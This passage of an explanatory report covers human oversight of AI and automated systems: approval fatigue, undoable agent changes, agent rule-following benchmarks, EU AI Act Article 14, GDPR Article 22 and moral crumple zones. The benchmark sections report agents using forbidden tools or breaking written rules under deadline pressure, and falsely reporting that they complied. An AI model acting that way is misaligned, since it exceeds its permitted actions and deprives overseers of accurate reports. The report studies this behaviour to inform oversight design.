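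An invented example shows how asking for fewer approvals can help. An agent takes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous, and a screening program decides which ones the reviewer sees. The dangerous actions are spread evenly among the requests, and *C* is 25.

| Requests shown | Dangerous actions among them | Average *r* | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 40 | 9 | 0.94 | 8.5 |
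| 10 | 5 | 1.00 | 5.0 |

A reviewer who sees every request misses an average of 4.4 dangerous actions because of fatigue. If the screening program sends the reviewer only 40 requests, it lets one dangerous action through and the reviewer misses about 0.5 more on average. If it sends only ten, the reviewer misses none, but the program lets five through.

Asking the reviewer about fewer actions helps only if the program is good at choosing which ones to send. If it picked 40 at random, they would include four dangerous ones on average, and the reviewer would stop 3.8, fewer than if they reviewed all 100. The program has to include at least six of the ten dangerous actions in its 40 requests to beat full review.

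Turan applied the model to 125 actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge, using risk scores from a real language model. With *C* at 25, the best policy was to ask about 64% of the actions, which let through 42% of the dangerous ones. Asking about every action let through 57%. With *C* at 50, the best policy was to ask about 72%. About two-thirds of the actions were dangerous by Turan's own classification, far more than in ordinary work, so these percentages are not forecasts of what would happen there.

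Nobody has measured this curve, and Turan states that the conclusion follows from assuming that reviewers tire in this way. Anthropic's experiment supports a decline, but its testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early on, whereas the curve starts at 100%. If we scale the whole curve down to start at 17%, showing 40 requests is still the best of the three options above, but the reviewer stops only 1.4 of the ten dangerous actions. Having something else that blocks dangerous actions therefore matters much more.

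Yan's results do not show that fewer requests make people more careful either. Participants who saw ten requests approved slightly more overreach than those who saw 18. Both numbers may be too low for fatigue to matter, so this comparison does not properly test the model. A proper test would give similar reviewers different numbers of requests and place the dangerous ones at random.

### Reviewing the result instead

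Another way to ask users for approval less often is to make actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command changed and undo it, and the user reviews the remaining changes together at the end. YoloFS still requires the user's approval before the agent reads a protected file, since nobody can undo the leak of a password.

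In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the task, so the agents left them for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without the system, and users had to step in less.

The final review shows people what happened to their files, which is easier to judge than a command. But a tired developer can skim a long list of changes just as easily as a permission request. The approach also cannot recall an email or reverse a payment.

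### Is the agent itself a procedure?

A coding agent chooses its own steps, so it is not an automated procedure. A company can still give it written procedures, as it would an employee. How useful these procedures are depends on how reliably the agent follows them.

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 65 office tasks in fictional companies, each with its own handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The agent received a short request, such as dealing with the day's emails, and had to find the rules that applied. Programs checked an average of about 13 requirements per task, including whether the agent had done anything the handbook prohibited. The best of 30 model configurations, using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met every requirement in 36.2% of its attempts. Most of the other leading models did so in less than 25%.

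The standard is so strict that an agent meeting each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, would also complete only about 36% of tasks perfectly. If it could miss one requirement per task, its score would rise to about 75%. Panavas and colleagues similarly found that allowing one miss roughly doubled the leaders' scores. The agents therefore followed most of the rules most of the time, but that is not good enough if the rule they miss prohibits a payment.

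Some of the agents' mistakes resemble human ones, such as forgetting details of a rule during a long task or obeying an email from someone without the authority to make the request. Others are harder to imagine in a person, such as carrying out a required check and then acting against its result. Agents also reported complying when they had not.

### Deadlines and obstacles

A deadline or an obstacle can change what an agent does, even though it does not get tired or frightened. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave earlier models two tools for the same job, one safe and one forbidden. The safe tool always returned an error. The models chose the forbidden tool more often when messages put them under pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 79% of the tests under pressure.

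More recent models also break rules in order to finish. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, gave 12 openly available models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. The right response was to do part of the work, stop and report. In some runs the agent had instructions to keep going until the task was done, and an automatic reminder if it stopped early. These are the average shares of runs in which agents broke the rule:

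| Where the rule was | Without pressure to finish | With pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In a company document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

When agents were under pressure to finish a task, 98.3% of their violations of rules in company documents happened after the rule had appeared on their screen. In a sample of these runs, the agent had usually written the rule down before breaking it. These agents put the task ahead of a rule they had read, whereas people under stress may overlook the rule.

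In one run an agent had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures and had only one. It stopped at first, but after the second reminder it noted that the emergency option was only for payments a bank had returned, and then used that option anyway. When the user had stated the rule directly, the same model refused to pay despite six reminders.

Individual models differed greatly from the averages. Under pressure to finish, the model GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the rules in documents, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%. Even without pressure, six models broke at least half of these rules and the other six broke hardly any. A company therefore cannot assume much about an agent without testing the model it plans to use. Lee and colleagues did not test any of the leading commercial models, so the results do not show how those would behave.

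The wording of a rule also affects whether models follow it. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models recommend a supplier for an office purchase. Ten of the models always chose a certified supplier when told that regulations required one. Compliance fell to 9% or less in every model when the prompt merely mentioned that a regulation existed and also described weak enforcement, a small fine and an employee in a hurry.

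The neutral wording never said what the regulation required, which makes that result less alarming. The certified suppliers also took seven or eight days to deliver, against two or three for the others, so an urgent order was a real reason to avoid them. But an explicit instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked restored full compliance in only one of the 12 models, and compliance in the rest ranged from 0% to 45%.

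Agents under pressure do not always break rules. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes an agent under low pressure that had to book a journey, found that no permitted train would arrive in time and refused to continue. A well-designed procedure should also stop when it reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for.

People may not find out when an agent has broken a rule. Okamoto and colleagues found that 96% of violations came with an explanation that mentioned the regulation, so a reader could have noticed. But in Lee and colleagues' sample of 178 violations that occurred only under pressure to finish, 60 of the final reports falsely stated that the agent had complied.

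### Putting the rule in code

It is more reliable to let the agent choose its actions and have an ordinary program enforce the rules. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) compared this approach with two alternatives on customer-service tasks, some of which the written procedure forbade. Putting the procedure in the agent's instructions blocked 94% of the forbidden tasks, but the agent completed only 64% of the permitted ones. When a second language model checked every action, the system blocked 98% of the forbidden tasks but completed only 24% of the permitted ones.

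In the banking tasks, the coded rules blocked everything forbidden, and the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed stayed at 70%. With the second model checking, that share was 42%. Automated reviewers also differ. Anthropic's classifier blocked very few harmless actions, while the second model made the agent nearly useless, as the 24% average shows.

Coded rules work well for these tasks because the procedures consist of conditions and numerical limits that a program can test. A program can also check whether a payment has two signatures, but it cannot tell whether the instruction "clean up old branches" includes branches on the shared server, so the agent has to ask the user.

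## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: what the law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The law relies on people to control AI systems, but testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands.

The requirement does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities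 must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore launch an AI recruitment system in November 2027 and never have to meet Article 14, as long as it sold only to private employers and left the design largely unchanged.

### Which systems are high-risk

The Act lists high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring, policing and border control. AI is also high-risk if it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that an outside body must assess for safety.

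An AI that helps pathologists choose samples for genetic tests would probably be high-risk as a medical device. A bail score might also be high-risk, if a simple points system counts as AI. Aircraft and cars have their own safety laws, so Article 14 does not apply directly to autopilots or robotaxis, although regulators must take its requirements into account when they write aviation rules on AI. Military systems are exempt. A coding agent is not high-risk merely because it can delete files.

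According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 state that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose. A program that ranks job applicants therefore stays high-risk, and subject to the rules, even if a manager makes every hiring decision.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable its overseers to do five things:

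| Clause | The overseer must be able to |
|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias, which the clause mentions by name |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output |
| 4(e) | Interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state |

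Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy, because in Skitka's experiment it did not help students notice events the system had failed to announce. A stop button also has limits, because a loan-scoring program can stop at any moment, but an insulin pump that stops altogether can harm the patient. The pump's maker therefore has to determine a safe state in advance.

Overseers need the abilities listed in Article 14 only "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act does not set a minimum share of errors that they must catch or a minimum time for a decision. A company might therefore supply a clear display, an override button and a warning about automation bias, and claim to comply without showing that overseers catch the system's mistakes.

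### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing a face from a street camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. EU or national lawmakers can waive this check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Those are the areas where a wrong match is most likely to lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

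A second checker helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both confirm only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. But lookalikes are more likely to fool both checkers. If half of the false matches are lookalikes, and each checker confirms 50% of those and 10% of the rest, both confirm 13%. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and always agrees, both confirm 30%.

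### The maker's duties and the user's

The Act calls a system's maker the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where that is feasible, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must follow the instructions and choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend it if normal use may be dangerous. In a hospital, for example, the provider decides whether the screen shows which cells the AI counted, and the hospital decides how long the pathologist has to look.

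Many organisations are not ready to prove that they meet these duties. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams often point to an organisational chart as evidence of oversight. A chart shows who is in charge, but not whether they have time to check anything. The Omnibus relaxed a general duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI, so organisations now only have to support staff learning, but they must still choose trained overseers.

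### Guidance so far

The Commission must publish guidelines on how to apply the oversight rules. Its May 2026 drafts covered only which systems are high-risk, as Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) explain in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*. It does not appear to have published any guidelines on oversight since.

The *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding document from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, generally recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. Article 14 does not require this. In one of the guideline's examples, a doctor approves every dose that an insulin pump proposes. Many commercial pumps adjust insulin about every five minutes, or 288 times a day, which is far too often for a doctor to examine each change. Validating every action could also cause the approval fatigue seen among users of coding agents.

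The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, is more cautious about what a person can contribute. Its *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) stresses that how well oversight works depends heavily on its design. An earlier EDPS report listed common myths about automated decisions. One, according to Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making Systems per the EDPS* (2025), is that systems reliably hand over control in unusual situations. Most cannot detect when they have reached their limits well enough to do that.

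### The right to a human decision under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

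Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation can avoid it by involving a person. This gives the organisation a reason to hire someone who approves everything. Regulators therefore look at what the person does. The Dutch data protection authority's consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) treats a decision made without meaningful human intervention as solely automated.

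The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. A bank clerk's formal approval does not change that if the score in practice determined the outcome.

The GDPR and the AI Act complement each other, since the GDPR gives rights to the people affected and Article 14 regulates the design of the system. But Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that neither law pays enough attention to the quality of oversight.

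### Green's case against relying on overseers

In 2022 Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, published *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, based on a survey of 41 such policies. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments allow algorithms in important decisions on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. This protects the public only if overseers can recognise bad recommendations and correct them.
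3. Research shows that people cannot do so reliably. They accept wrong advice and reject good advice, and explanations do not consistently help.
4. Requiring oversight therefore provides little protection.
5. It still makes flawed algorithms seem acceptable, and shifts responsibility from the agencies and companies behind them to the overseers.

Green concludes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the decision democratically.

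The evidence for the third step is strong but not uniform. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm, but the judge in the Wisconsin trial demanded cash unnecessarily far less often than someone following the score would have. The fifth step is harder to test, because nobody has measured how many agencies would have rejected an algorithm if they could not promise human oversight. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling on COMPAS fits Green's claim, since the court accepted a secret score on the condition that it did not determine the sentence.

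### What else oversight is for

People who are poor at catching errors may still be useful for other reasons. A defendant or benefit claimant may want someone who can listen to an objection and give reasons. Some people also consider it degrading for a machine alone to decide their case, however accurate it is. A human decision-maker, unlike software, can also be held responsible for the result.

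These are good reasons to involve a person, but not necessarily in every case. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a month and can pay for 100 hours of review. If staff check everything, each case gets 36 seconds. If they review only the 200 decisions that people contest, each gets half an hour, enough to read a letter and call the claimant. But reviewing only contested decisions misses people who do not know they can appeal or are afraid to, so the agency should also review a random sample.

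Another reply to Green is that an organisation can test its overseers rather than assume they will succeed or fail. Green largely agrees, since he wants evidence before deployment. But he would keep the algorithm out of use until the agency has shown that oversight works, whereas Article 14 requires effective oversight without specifying how to prove it.

### Moral crumple zones

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of her examples was the Air France 447 crash, after which the public focused largely on the pilots.

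In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and the National Transportation Safety Board criticised the company for doing too little about complacency among its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

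The driver had neglected the job, so some of the blame was fair. But Uber had asked one person to watch a system that usually needed no help, and people predictably fail at that task.

The AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers, which face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking them. That gives companies a reason to support their overseers, but it does not stop an employer from blaming an overseer for a mistake, especially if the overseer had formal authority to intervene but no time to do so. Logs of how long the overseer had to act and what the screen showed would make it easier to judge who was at fault.

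### Designing checks that people can do

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites Sarah Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for an effective overseer. The overseer must have the power to intervene, know enough to see when to do so, be in control of themselves (not exhausted, for example) and want to do the job well. Articles 14 and 26 mostly address power and knowledge, and neither mentions fatigue, workload or incentives.

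**Fewer and better-placed checks** reduce overload. Faas and colleagues held four workshops in which 12 people with grading experience oversaw an AI that had marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most began by re-marking everything, which they found impossible and frustrating. They then suggested concentrating on students who had narrowly failed or on answers where the AI was least confident. Two groups left out the option to accept or reject each answer so that overseers would not feel obliged to judge them all. The workshops did not measure whether these ideas caught more errors. Sorting by confidence would hide mistakes that the AI made confidently, so overseers would still need to check some answers at random.

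Overseers need time and authority to refuse, because they may see a mistake and still let it pass. From 2014, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, blamed this partly on lack of time and fear of how superiors would react. A low override rate is a reason to check the software, though it does not prove that the software was wrong. Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2025) lists freedom from repercussions among the European supervisor's conditions for oversight. Mitchell and colleagues would also remove productivity targets that penalise careful review, and bar people from giving approvals that benefit them.

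**Independent information** counteracts anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar ways of making people think first. Participants using these designs followed wrong advice less often than those who got the advice with an explanation, but they liked the designs less. An organisation that chooses software by user satisfaction may therefore end up with worse oversight.

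Planted errors show whether overseers are still paying attention, and may help them stay attentive. People overlook things they rarely encounter. In an experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search simulated luggage images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert.

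Planted errors also allow an organisation to estimate how many real errors slip through. If an overseer catches a share *c* of the planted errors and finds *k* real ones, the number of real errors missed is about

*k*(1 − *c*) / *c*

An overseer who catches 30 of 40 planted errors and finds 12 real ones has probably missed about four real ones. With only 40 planted errors, the true number missed could easily be anywhere from two to eight. The estimate also depends on the planted errors being as hard to spot as the real ones.

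AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode of this kind, but only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause real harm. However, overseers who know they are in a test may be more careful than usual. A live system could plant errors if it withdrew them before anyone acted on them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the results to judge staff.

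If developers train an AI on its users' approvals, careless approval can also make the system worse. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the AI may learn to produce confident summaries that tired people accept. Testing the overseers would show which approvals are too unreliable to train on. This feedback loop is plausible, but they give no observed example of it.

**Rotation** addresses the decline in attention during long periods of monitoring. EU rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of viewing X-ray images at a time. Rotation suits short, separate cases like these images. It is riskier for an agent's long task, because each new overseer has to learn what has already happened and information can get lost, as it does when doctors hand over patients.

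Practice without the AI tool is meant to prevent loss of skill. The evidence that this loss occurs in colonoscopy is mixed, and nobody has established how much practice would prevent it. If the AI improves detection, doctors who practise without it on real patients may miss more abnormalities, so a hospital could use recorded examinations instead.

Institutional review before deployment deals with failures that no overseer can correct, such as a score that predicts the wrong thing or a workload that nobody could manage. Under the AI Act, public bodies and some private companies must assess the effects on people's rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, the assessment must describe the human oversight measures. It does not have to show that they work, and it does not need public approval, so it falls well short of what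 Green proposed. There is little direct evidence that such reviews prevent harm, but Boeing's assumptions about pilots show what can happen when a manufacturer relies on people to respond correctly without testing whether they will.

### Human control of weapons

The AI Act does not apply to military systems, for which commitments to human control are mostly political. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither specifies how much time a person must have or what information they must see.

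American officials have defended the flexible wording by arguing that protecting a ship from incoming missiles requires faster decisions than a planned strike does. The policy also requires testing and, for some weapons, approval by senior officials. But an arrangement can satisfy the phrase "human judgment" and still leave a person almost no chance of making a good decision.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They lacked their full communications equipment, which could have given them a better picture of the airspace, and their training had not prepared them well for false alarms. The Patriot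 crew controlled the decision to fire but lacked the time and information to make it well.

Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, argued in Military Times that someone whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is "a design failure". His main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s. It often stopped with an unclear error message, and operators learned to press P to continue. Software faults led to six overdoses, three of them fatal. In one case, the operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly repeated the dose.

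Dickerson also thinks that an illusion of oversight is worse than no oversight. That is true only if commanders would be more careful with a weapon they knew nobody was checking, which is plausible but unproven. It is easier to test whether the oversight is an illusion. An army could mix false targets into its exercises, give operators the same time and information as in combat, and count how many of the false targets they approve.
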